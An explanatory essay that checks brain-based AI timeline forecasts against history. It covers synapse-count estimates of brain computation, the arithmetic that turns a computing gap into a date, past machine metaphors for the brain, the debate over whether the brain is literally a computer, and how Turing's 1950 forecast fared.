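# Past Comparisons of Brain and Machine as a Check on Brain-Based AI Forecasts

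## What a brain-based AI forecast claims

A brain-based AI forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some ability, based on an estimate of the human brain's size or computing power. Usually, a forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, works out when computers of that power will be affordable, and expects machines to match human intellectual work at about that time. People have made such forecasts since about 1950, when electronic computers first gave them something to count and compare with the brain. A related but older kind of comparison, the technological metaphor, explains the brain by its likeness to a machine such as a telephone exchange and need not involve a date. Both have long records, which provide some evidence of how far to trust current brain-based forecasts.

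### Neurons, parameters and operations

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. Each has a long projection, the axon, which branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a certain level, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage in the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists several kinds of signalling that this simplified account omits, including chemicals that diffuse between cells and direct electrical junctions.

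Some of this vocabulary also applies to artificial neural networks, the programs behind most leading AI systems. A network consists of layers of connected nodes, also called neurons, and each connection has an adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the nodes as loosely inspired by biological neurons. The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, and forecasters often compare one parameter to one synapse.

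Two measures of computing power have confusingly similar names. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers written in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is how many of these operations a machine performs each second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens FLOP to a stock and FLOP/s to a flow. For example, a machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second, completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

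The computation used to train an AI model is measured differently from the computation used to run it. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in response to its mistakes, and the relevant figure is the total FLOP. The finished model processes new input with fixed parameters, and the relevant figure is the FLOP per second needed to keep up with the work. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

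The computation a language model needs can be estimated from its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a detailed brain-based forecast of "transformative" AI, counts roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time a simple network processes an input. Running a language model therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. For training, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI development, uses the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, which is only about three times as much computation per token as running the model. Training takes so much computation in total because it uses so many tokens, 300 billion in the case of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

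### Resemblance, rate and timing

People who compare brains with computers may be making any of three claims. The resemblance claim is that the brain works like a certain machine. The rate claim is that the brain does the equivalent of about N operations per second. The timing claim is that AI will match people at about the date when computers reach N. Writers often treat these as one claim, although a person can consistently accept the resemblance claim and doubt the rate claim, or accept the rate claim and doubt the timing claim.

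A brain and a telephone exchange both connect lines, in a sense, but that likeness does not determine a value of N. Even someone who regards the brain as a computer has to decide which event inside it counts as an operation. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) treated the brain as a type of computer but found that neither of the usual measures of computer speed quite suited it. He proposed counting synapse operations or measuring the total distance that all nerve impulses travel in a second.

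The rate claim can also be true even if the resemblance claim is false. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that brains do not perform arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s is a translation of the brain's activity into a computer's units. Carlsmith's estimates require only that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, however the brain does them.

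Most of the difficulty lies in getting from a computing rate to a date. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance, given suitable software. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, yet no AI system of that year came close to matching the full range of human abilities. Both can be true because a computer can be fast enough to run a program that nobody yet knows how to write or can afford to train. The computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the training problem with GPT-3, which would take tens to hundreds of years to train on the medium-sized computers that suffice to run it.

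The timing claim is thus mainly a claim about AI research, and neuroscience alone cannot settle it. Moravec defended it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), arguing that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had earlier held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, as Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). If McCarthy was right, the date at which hardware reaches N has little bearing on when AI arrives.

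AI could also match people before computers reach N. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to cross a river and has only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, an estimate of the brain's computing power is at best an amount that would be enough. The timing claim can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a wrong forecast alone is not enough to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the brain, the hardware or the link between them.

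### The synapse sum and the lifetime sum

The most common way to find N is to multiply the number of synapses by the average number of signals each receives per second. With 10^14 synapses and one signal per second, the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second. Merkle used 10^15 synapses and ten signals per second, which gives 10^16.

Both inputs are uncertain, but the number of neurons is less uncertain than the number of synapses per neuron. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is based on four brains, according to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024). The two studies it reanalyses support averages anywhere from about 61 to 99 billion, a range of less than a factor of two. Estimates of synapses per neuron run from 1,000 to 10,000, which gives the tenfold range in the total.

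The signalling rate is harder to estimate because recordings may favour the most active cells. Many of the experts Carlsmith consulted used one to ten spikes per second. Carlsmith preferred 0.1 to 1, partly because spikes use energy. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's rates, the result falls to between 10^13 and 10^15.

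A rough check is possible for the cortex alone. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives it about 16 billion neurons. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, a paper on computer hardware for simulating neurons, cites averages of 8,000 input synapses per cortical neuron and about three spikes per second at each synapse. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 4 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second, which is within the range of the basic sum. However, the check uses the same method as the basic sum, so it cannot detect a fault in that method. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the published estimates of this type, which differ mostly in their inputs and would all mislead if the approach were wrong.

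Converting synaptic operations into FLOP requires one more assumption. On a simple view, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. People who think signal timing or synaptic chemistry is important to the computation will assume more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which it attributes to the lack of a canonical answer to how much computation a brain does. It adopts 10^16 as a convenient unit, but cautions that a computer of that speed would not necessarily reproduce a human mind and draws no conclusion about AI timelines.

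The synapse calculation gives a rate, which is relevant to the computing power needed to run a human-level system. To get a total they can compare with training compute, forecasters multiply the rate by time. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra reached the same total using 32 years. Any error in the rate changes the total by the same factor. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* starts from 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s and arrives at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

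A computer running at 10^18 FLOP/s could perform the lifetime total of 10^24 operations in about twelve days. This might not produce anything like an adult mind, because the total omits whatever evolution built into the brain before birth and assumes that a machine learns about as efficiently as a child.

### Turning a gap into a date

Suppose that a forecaster has chosen a threshold, the amount of computing that is supposed to be enough for human-level AI. The gap is the threshold divided by what an affordable computer delivers today. If computing power at a given price grows by the same factor every year, the gap closes once the yearly factor, multiplied by itself often enough, equals the gap. Taking logarithms gives the number of years:

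years = log10(gap) / log10(yearly growth factor)

The top of the fraction is the gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the bottom is the orders of magnitude gained per year.

If a forecaster in the year 2000 sets the threshold at 10^16 FLOP/s and can buy a machine that does 10^13, the gap is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the yearly gain is 0.176 orders of magnitude. Dividing 3 by 0.176 gives about 17 years, so the forecast date is 2017. A threshold of 10^14 would bring it forward to about 2006. The whole hundredfold range of the basic synapse sum therefore shifts the date by only about eleven years, which helps explain why forecasters could disagree widely about the brain and still name similar dates. The growth rate deserves at least as much scrutiny, since with the threshold back at 10^16, growth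 by a factor of 1.3 a year moves the date to 2026.

The formula can also be used in reverse to test someone else's assumptions. Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the gap at a factor of one million and said it could close in ten years, which requires roughly fourfold growth every year.

The calculation for training compute is the same, except that the gap is in total FLOP and more than hardware contributes to growth. Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to Cotra's report, separates how much compute training will need from when a developer will be able to afford it, which depends on computer prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. When these improve together, their yearly factors multiply. Every version produces a hardware forecast, a date by which a certain amount of computing will be available. It becomes a capability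 forecast, a date by which machines will be able to do something, only if the timing claim also holds.

### Scoring forecasts and discounting them

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. When they forecast dates, about half of the events should happen by their median dates, and about 80% should happen within the ranges to which they give an 80% chance. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, each with a stated probability and an event clear enough for others to agree on whether it has happened. Hardware forecasts usually describe events that clear, but capability forecasts often do not, because "matching people" can mean many things.

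A technological metaphor, unlike a dated forecast, can't be scored as true or false. Comparing the brain to a telephone exchange may help or hinder research, and later work may show that the comparison left out a great deal, but it doesn't predict that anything will happen by a particular date. A series of abandoned metaphors is therefore evidence about how people explain the brain. It is much weaker evidence about errors in dated forecasts, and it doesn't show whether those forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

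When past forecasts of a certain type have given dates that turned out badly wrong, a new forecast of the same type may need adjusting. If the earlier forecasts were ten years too early on average, the natural correction is to shift the date, so that 2017 in the example above becomes 2027. If they missed by large amounts in both directions, shifting the date is not justified, and it is better to widen the range around 2017. Poor performance can also be a reason to give the method less weight and rely more on other evidence.

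Cotra made all three adjustments to the lifetime sum, but for reasons related to AI engineering and the economics of the field, not the record of earlier forecasts. She raised the median to about a thousand times the original 10^24 FLOP, used a range spanning many orders of magnitude, and gave the approach a weight of just 5% in the final forecast, according to Epoch AI. Reducing the weight brings the expected date of AI forward if the other evidence points to an earlier date than the brain-based forecast does.

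## Machines used to explain the brain, from water pipes to computers

Critics of the comparison between brains and computers often argue from history. In *The empty brain*, the psychologist Robert Epstein lists the machines and substances that people have used to explain human intelligence over the past 2,000 years, and predicts that the computer metaphor "will certainly be cast aside at some point" too. Tests did force scientists to give up parts of most of these metaphors. But before electronic computers, people very rarely predicted when a machine would think, so the earlier metaphors don't amount to a long series of failed forecasts.

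### Fountains, clocks and a mill

From the second century, physicians followed Galen in believing that "animal spirits" travelled down the nerves and produced movement, but they never agreed on what the spirits were. In the early 1630s, René Descartes proposed a mechanism in his *Treatise on the Human Being*. He compared the nerves to the water pipes of the fountains in royal gardens, the spirits to the water, and the muscles to the engines and springs that the water drove. He likened an object that touches the body to a visitor who steps on a hidden flagstone and unknowingly makes a mechanical Neptune advance with his trident. In his account, the soul sits in the brain like a fountain-keeper at the place where all the pipes meet, and can start, stop or redirect the flow.

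If muscles move because fluid flows into them from the brain, as this account held, a muscle cut off from the brain should stay still, and a contracting muscle should swell. The Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam tested both predictions in the 1660s. He removed a frog's thigh muscle with its nerve attached and irritated the nerve with scissors. The muscle contracted, although nothing could have reached it from the brain.

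For the second test, Swammerdam sealed a muscle inside a glass syringe with a drop of water in the narrow end. A swelling muscle would have pushed the drop outwards. With the thigh muscle, the drop hardly moved. With a frog's beating heart, it sank noticeably, probably because the heart squeezed air trapped inside it. Neither result fitted Descartes' theory. Swammerdam trusted the larger effect and explained away the smaller one, although the thigh muscle had correctly shown that muscles keep the same volume when they contract.

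Animal spirits nevertheless survived for more than a century. Swammerdam's full account did not appear until the 1730s, long after his death, and even its editor, the physician Herman Boerhaave, went on defending the spirits. Descartes's basic outline of the reflex lasted. In it, a stimulus sets off a signal in a nerve and the body moves without a conscious decision. His theory of the signal was wrong but precise enough to test, whereas the vaguer theory before it had led to no important discoveries in about 1,500 years.

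Descartes also compared the body's functions to those of a clock, which follow from its weights and wheels. The anatomist Nicolaus Steno drew a research method from this way of thinking. He reasoned that if the brain is a machine, anatomists should take it apart and find out what the pieces do separately and together (Cowles, 2020, *Peak Brain*). No single experiment could refute the claim that the brain is a machine, because it is so general. A more specific idea was that sensations press on the brain and leave their shape there, which is where the word "impression" comes from. According to the biologist Matthew Cobb (2021), in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, there was never any evidence that sensations do this. The idea was abandoned, but neuroscientists still use Steno's method.

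In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz used the image of a mill to argue against mechanical explanations of perception, though it is often listed with the fountain and the clock. He asked readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged until they could walk inside it, as into a mill. They would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. No experiment could settle the matter, and versions of the argument are still in use. Cobb cites the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who wrote in 1974 that a person who built an exact simulation of a brain from a complete wiring diagram would have simulated its workings without understanding them.

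Descartes and Leibniz both gave reasons to doubt that a machine could think, and neither offered a date for one that would. Descartes thought reason required a soul, which only God could supply. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that no machine would ever use words or adapt to new situations as flexibly as people do.

### Telegraph wires

In 1791 Luigi Galvani proposed that nerves work by electricity, rather than by the fluid of earlier theories. He compared a muscle fibre to a Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge between its inner and outer surfaces. After the telegraph was developed in the late 1830s, writers could compare the nervous system to a machine that carried messages by electricity. Alfred Smee, an English inventor, took the comparison literally. Cobb quotes his 1850 claim that animals "really have electro-telegraphic communication in the nervous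 system".

A telegraph signal seems to arrive at once, so comparing nerves to telegraph wires suggested that nerve signals would be practically instantaneous. At about that time, the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz measured their speed. He stimulated a frog's nerve close to the muscle, then farther away, and timed both contractions. He divided the extra distance by the extra delay and got roughly 27 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes about 37 milliseconds to travel one metre, far longer than a pulse takes in a short wire, so it cannot be an ordinary electric current.

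Helmholtz already knew that nerves were slow when he compared them to telegraph wires in 1863. His point was that the same kind of wire can ring a bell or explode a mine, depending on the apparatus at its end. He argued that all nerves likewise carry one kind of signal, and that sensations differ because the brain interprets the signals differently. This part of the comparison has held up well. Neuroscientists still regard a spike in the nerve from the eye and a spike in the nerve from the ear as the same kind of event.

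Telegraph engineering also supplied some of the mathematics of nerves. In the 1850s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how a voltage spreads along an undersea cable, which has a conducting core inside an insulating layer. An axon has a similar layout, with conducting fluid inside a thin membrane. Allowing for current that leaks out through the membrane, physiologists write the cable equation as:

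λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here V is the voltage above its resting level at distance x along the axon and time t, λ is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value, and τ measures how slowly the membrane charges. If λ is 5 millimetres, a steady voltage falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value within 5 centimetres, so a nerve that worked only as a cable could not carry a usable signal the length of an arm.

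In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane of a squid's giant axon at different voltages, wrote equations for those currents, and combined them with the cable equation. The currents, which a telegraph wire lacks, renew the signal at each point along the axon, so it does not fade. From their measurements, Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they observed a speed of 21.2. The telegraph was a poor guide to what powers the signal, but Thomson's mathematics became part of the correct theory. So did Galvani's comparison, in a sense, since the equations treat the membrane as a store of electric charge.

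In 1894, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal rejected the telegraph as a model of the whole brain, because a fixed grid of wires cannot form new connections and the brain improves with exercise. He did use the telegraph to describe a single neuron, which receives, transmits and distributes a current.

Smee probably came closest to a forecast. In 1851 he described devices for representing words and reasoning mechanically, and judged that a complete machine, holding every word, would cover more ground than London. Later brain-based forecasts also use an estimate of size, but Smee concluded from his that nobody could ever make the machine work.

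### The telephone exchange

Comparing the brain to a telephone exchange partly overcomes Cajal's objection, because an operator can connect any line to any other. The philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain "a kind of central telephonic exchange", which puts a call through or delays it. Others extended the comparison to memory. *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain* (Abrahams, 2018) describes a version in which associations between memories correspond to the wires that join callers at the switchboard.

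If a learned habit depends on one connection, cutting it should remove that habit and leave others intact. From the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley looked for such connections. He trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of cortex of different sizes from different places, and tested the rats again. The rats made more errors when he removed more cortex, but where he removed it made little difference. He also made cuts between regions of the cortex to break the supposed connections, with little effect. After about thirty years, he still had not found where a memory was stored.

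Lashley's results were strong evidence against the idea that each memory has its own line, but they did not show that memories have no location. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch or smell, and critics objected at the time that a rat that had lost one sense could rely on another. Researchers have since located some simpler memories. For instance, when a rabbit learns to blink at a tone, the habit depends on a small region of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

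The idea that learning changes connections has held up better than the comparison with a switchboard. By 1970 the neuroscientist Eric Kandel was tracing the connections between the neurons that a sea slug, *Aplysia*, uses to withdraw its gill. He later identified chemical changes at the slug's synapses when it learns, and went on to share a Nobel Prize. Cobb sees no sign that scientists are abandoning the phrase "wiring diagram", which they took from telephone and telegraph engineering, but he also describes its limits. A circuit of about 30 neurons in a lobster's stomach can produce very different behaviours, and very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. A switchboard also lacks even simple feedback loops.

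Bergson compared the brain to a telephone exchange. He used the comparison to limit the brain's role, and argued that memories were not stored in the brain, so he had no reason to predict that an exchange would think.

### Logic networks and the digital computer

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical model of the neuron. At each step, a model neuron fires if enough of its inputs are active and otherwise stays silent. A neuron with two inputs performs the logical operation AND if it needs both to be active, and OR if it needs only one. By adding inputs that prevent firing, McCulloch and Pitts could build networks for any logical function of this kind. They suggested that the real nervous system works by such logic, an idea Cobb calls "influential but mistaken".

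McCulloch and Pitts published their model neurons before the first general-purpose electronic computers were running, so the comparison between brain and computer did not come from studying a finished machine. The mathematician John von Neumann then drew on their model neurons when he helped to design such computers. The word "computer" first meant a person who did calculations. According to Cowles, Cobb's longer history of neuroscience describes machines and theories of the brain influencing each other.

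Experiments supported the general idea more than the details. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, working with Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts, published recordings from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. Some fibres responded strongly to a small, dark, moving spot and hardly at all to changes in overall brightness. The frog's eye was evidently doing much of the analysis before any signal reached the brain. This was good evidence that neurons process information, but the fibres' responses varied by degree and did not look much like AND and OR gates. Pitts had also conceded in 1955 that the wiring was approximate. Cells of one type in one area connect to cells in another, but nothing determines in advance which individual cells will connect.

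Von Neumann compared brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Epstein quotes his description of the nervous system as "prima facie digital", which means only that it looks digital at first sight. Von Neumann went on to discuss chemical processes that are not digital and the use of spike frequency to represent quantities. He argued that the brain works at much lower precision than a computer and probably uses a different mathematical language. The model neuron of 1943, an ancestor of today's artificial neural networks, has had more practical success as a design for machines than as a description of brains.

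Von Neumann compared the number and speed of neurons with those of electronic components, but did not predict when a machine would think. Alan Turing had already made such a prediction in 1950, for the end of the century.

### Few dates before 1945

Cobb and Abrahams mention no one who used a comparison of the brain to pipes, clocks, telegraphs or telephones to forecast when a machine would think. Neither was looking for such forecasts, so one may still turn up in an old magazine or lecture. But if people in every age had regularly made them, the histories should contain clearer signs of it.

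Some people did predict powerful machines. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would eventually rule over people, but he reasoned from Darwin's theory of evolution and gave no date. In the 1930s the inventor Nikola Tesla expected that in the twenty-first century robots would do the work once done by slaves. He gave a rough date, but only for labour, and he did not derive it from the size or speed of the brain.

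The gap exists because, before the computer, nobody had a quantity to count in both the brain and the machine. Descartes could not count the brain's pores or work out how many fountains would equal a brain. Cajal's generation established only towards the end of the nineteenth century that the nervous system consists of separate cells, and engineers had no common measure of computing speed until they had computers.

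For nearly 400 years, people have claimed that the brain resembles a machine, but they have used such claims to predict a date for AI only since about 1950. Those forecasts all rely on the computer. Nobody is known to have made a dated forecast by comparing the brain to a fountain, telegraph or telephone exchange, so the record doesn't support the claim that every age made the same failed prediction.

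### Lists of discarded metaphors

Much of the evidence that scientists always compare the brain to the latest technology, and are always wrong, comes from short lists of past metaphors, several of which share a source. Epstein took his list from *In Our Own Image* (2015), a book by the AI expert George Zarkadakis, which describes six metaphors from clay to the computer. Abrahams relies on the same book for much of her ancient and early modern history. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, cites both Zarkadakis and Epstein for a similar series. History News Network's *The brain is not a computer* is an extract from Epstein's essay, centred on his list. Because these four texts share sources, their agreement provides little more evidence than one of them would alone.

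Some of the entries are also doubtful. Epstein writes that the invention of hydraulic engineering in the third century BCE made it popular to explain the mind by the flow of bodily fluids, or humours. Abrahams credits that theory to Hippocrates, who died in about 370 BCE, so on these dates the explanation came before the technology. Epstein also writes that Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph, but the passage Cobb quotes compares nerves to telegraph wires. The first entry, a body of clay that a god fills with spirit, isn't a machine.

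The philosopher John Searle compiled a different list, which the IT History Society reproduces with his name misspelt and without saying where it appeared. Searle recalls hearing in childhood that the brain was a telephone switchboard. He adds a telegraph from the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, hydraulic and electromagnetic systems from Freud, and a mill from Leibniz, though Leibniz used the mill as an objection to such comparisons. He also reports that some ancient Greeks likened the brain to a catapult, but gives no source beyond "I am told". The list was an aside in an argument about computers, and he doesn't seem to have meant it as a survey.

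Compilers also disagree about which machine each thinker compared the brain to. Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, says Freud compared it to a steam engine. He lists Descartes under hydraulic pumps, while Epstein puts him with automata driven by springs and gears. Descartes mentions fountains, clocks, mills and a church organ, so a compiler can choose whichever best fits the sequence.

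The larger problem is that a list of discarded metaphors leaves out the comparisons that worked. Marcus mentions the comparison of the heart to a pump, which physiologists still accept. Epstein describes the theories that followed the electrical discoveries of the 1700s as "largely metaphorical", yet in 1848 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond measured electrical activity in a frog's nerve. Successful comparisons can also stop looking like comparisons. Few neuroscientists who speak of a neural circuit, for example, think of it as a discarded metaphor. Baria and Cross (2021) observe in *The brain is a computer is a brain* that scientific metaphors can enter everyday language so thoroughly that people no longer notice them.

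Cobb's history is more reliable because he quotes the original writers with dates and asks what each comparison contributed. He includes one that is still in use, the wiring diagram, and one that never caught on, the comparison of memory to a hologram. However, he deals mainly with comparisons to wires, so we cannot estimate from his examples how often machine metaphors in general fail. To estimate that, a historian would need to include the successes and compare them with explanations of the brain that used no machine. Galen's undefined spirits, for example, lasted far longer than Descartes' pipes and explained less.

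### The dispute over the computer

Even if every earlier metaphor for the brain failed, the computer metaphor could still be right, so its critics also argue against it directly. Epstein describes a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory and then draws it again while looking at a real one. The first drawing is much poorer, and Epstein concludes that the brain stores no representation of the bill. The exercise suggests that people keep no exact copy, but it does not rule out a less detailed representation, because a computer that had saved only a rough summary of a picture would also draw it poorly.

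Epstein's other main example is a baseball player running to catch a ball. The player doesn't need to calculate where it will land, and can just keep moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship with the surroundings. Epstein calls this method free of computation. But an engineer could program a robot to follow the same rule, so whether the player is computing depends on what counts as computing. Within about two months of Epstein's essay, Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) replied that genomes, immune systems and brains all seem to process information.

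In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a more careful objection. He defines a computer as something programmable, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully determine behaviour in advance. He then asks what the brain's program is and who writes it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a separate mind programs the brain, but most neuroscientists reject that view. They might say instead that evolution programs the brain or that the brain programs itself, but Brette regards both as figures of speech. Synaptic weights are a candidate for the program. However, a program needs fixed hardware to run on, and a living brain continually rebuilds all its parts.

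Brette was answering Richards and Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI. They define a computer as physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, meaning any function whose values can be found by a step-by-step procedure. A person with pencil and paper can follow any such procedure, given enough time, so they hold that the brain is literally a computer. They accept that it works nothing like a laptop. They think the two sides are mostly using the word "computer" in different senses.

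Brette replies that the words "in theory" hide the difficulty. Someone could in theory assemble a large pile of electronic parts into a circuit for any function, but the pile is not yet a computer. Likewise, an observer might rewire a cat's brain to play chess, but the cat cannot do the rewiring itself. He grants that an educated person following instructions is a computer in a trivial sense. For him, the question is whether seeing, moving and deciding also consist of small steps of calculation. Answering it requires evidence, not just a definition of "computer" broad enough to include a clerk doing long division.

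Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, also argues that the brain is literally a computer, but he does not rely on computer science's definition. He argues that the theory of computation does not determine which physical objects compute, just as number theory does not determine how to count clouds. His test is whether a mechanism manipulates representations by changing the property that does the representing. A digital computer might represent 86 by a pattern of high and low voltages, and an analog one by a single element at 86 volts. In both machines, changing a voltage can be part of a computation, but painting an element red cannot.

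Maley applies the test to a moth escaping bats. The moth's ear produces spikes more often as a bat's call gets louder. The moth steers away when the spike rate is low and makes sudden evasive movements when it is high. Maley counts this as computation, probably of an analog kind, because the spike rate represents loudness and the moth's neural circuits act on that rate. He doesn't require a program, since people computed with slide rules long before software. His account could turn out to be false, which is an advantage over a definition that settles the matter in advance. But it depends on an agreed meaning of "representation", and Maley admits that neuroscientists disagree about what the word means.

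Marcus thinks most critics are attacking an outdated kind of computer, which runs a stored program one step at a time. Modern machines do many things at once, and many early ones were analog. He and two colleagues suggested starting from a chip with blocks of logic that engineers can reconfigure for different tasks, though they did not think the brain is literally such a chip.

Abrahams suggests that the likeness seems natural because people build machines to do human work, so the results look similar even if the methods are entirely different. Brette calls the comparison a double metaphor. Engineers first borrowed words such as "memory" from human abilities to describe computers, and neuroscientists then borrowed them back to describe the brain. Some defenders answer that "computer" names an abstract property and involves no metaphor. Brette responds in *What is computational neuroscience?*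 that someone who "casts light" on a problem is using a metaphor even without a particular lamp in mind. He maintains his criticism in an abstract for a 2026 talk, *Brains beyond computers*, where he complains that cognitive science still treats the brain as an artefact that someone made for a purpose.

Baria and Cross ask how calling the brain a computer affects people who hear it, leaving aside whether it is true. They compare it with calling a gun a hole-puncher, which is accurate in a way but would be a dangerous public message. They worry that the metaphor makes minds seem simpler and computers wiser than they are. When Stanford's hospital gave administrators access to COVID-19 vaccines ahead of front-line staff, it blamed an "algorithm". Protesters directed their anger at the algorithm, although it was a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed. Baria and Cross also cite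 experiments in which a single word, such as "virus" or "beast" for crime, changed people's attitudes. These experiments didn't test the computer metaphor, so its effect is a reasonable guess.

Such comparisons may sway researchers too. Cowles suggests that the computer metaphor made some tasks look easier than they were and emboldened Turing to make his forecast. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to discuss with Turing whether a computer could simulate a whole human brain. Cowles quotes him as later saying that "it seemed easier then than it does now".

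### From a literal computer to a number

A victory for the literal side of this dispute would not give brain-based forecasters an operation count or a date. The definition that Richards and Lillicrap use concerns what a machine could compute eventually, no matter how slowly. A clerk who does one multiplication a minute satisfies it, and so does the supercomputer Fugaku, which is more than 10^19 times faster at about 4 × 10^17 operations per second.

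Maley's account makes it even harder to count the brain's operations. If the brain is an analog computer, its quantities can change smoothly, with no natural point where one operation ends and the next begins. Forecasters who count each spike at each synapse as one operation, as in the basic synapse sum, are then choosing that unit themselves.

The number of operations needed to simulate a neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations depends partly on the length of the time steps the programmer chooses. The program calculates the voltage at each step, so simulating one second in steps of 0.01 milliseconds takes ten times as many operations as in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The right length depends on how accurate the simulation has to be. Brette notes that the voltage in a real neuron does not change in numerical steps, so there is no true number of steps for neuroscientists to discover.

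Even if researchers agreed on the brain's rate of computation, the date would still be uncertain, because it also depends on computer prices and on whether researchers know what program to run. A forecast could also be correct even if Brette is right, because a machine could do all of a person's intellectual work even if nothing in the person's head could properly be called a program.

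## Dated forecasts from brain counts, 1950 to 2005

Between 1950 and 2005, several well-known forecasters compared brains with computers and named a year by which machines would think. Each forecast needs separate checks of its brain estimate, hardware date and capability date. Most of the hardware dates were fairly accurate, and those that were wrong were too early. Nearly all the capability dates that have passed were also too early. The later forecasters mostly named years from 2028 onwards, so their main predictions can't be checked yet.

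The brain estimates are the hardest part to score because nobody knows the true figure. As a rough standard, multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's firing rates gives 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

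Turing used the brain mainly to choose the storage figure. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He leaned toward the lower values and thought most of that storage held visual impressions, so 10^9 bits should be enough for the game, at least against a blind opponent. He doubted that computers needed to be faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

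The remaining task was to write the program. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. They would produce about 10^9 digits, close to the storage he had allowed. He hoped for a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. By his own account, the date depended more on the pace of programming than on the size of the brain.

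The hardware arrived early, since by Moravec's figures supercomputers in 1990 had about a billion bytes of memory, or 8 × 10^9 bits. But no program played the game that well in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations at an event in London. That arguably met Turing's standard, although the boy's age and imperfect English gave the judges a reason to excuse many poor answers.

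*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, provides stronger evidence. Interrogators talked to a person and a program side by side for five minutes. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time with similar instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so Turing's standard of 30% was not very demanding. Counting from this study, his forecast came true about 25 years late.

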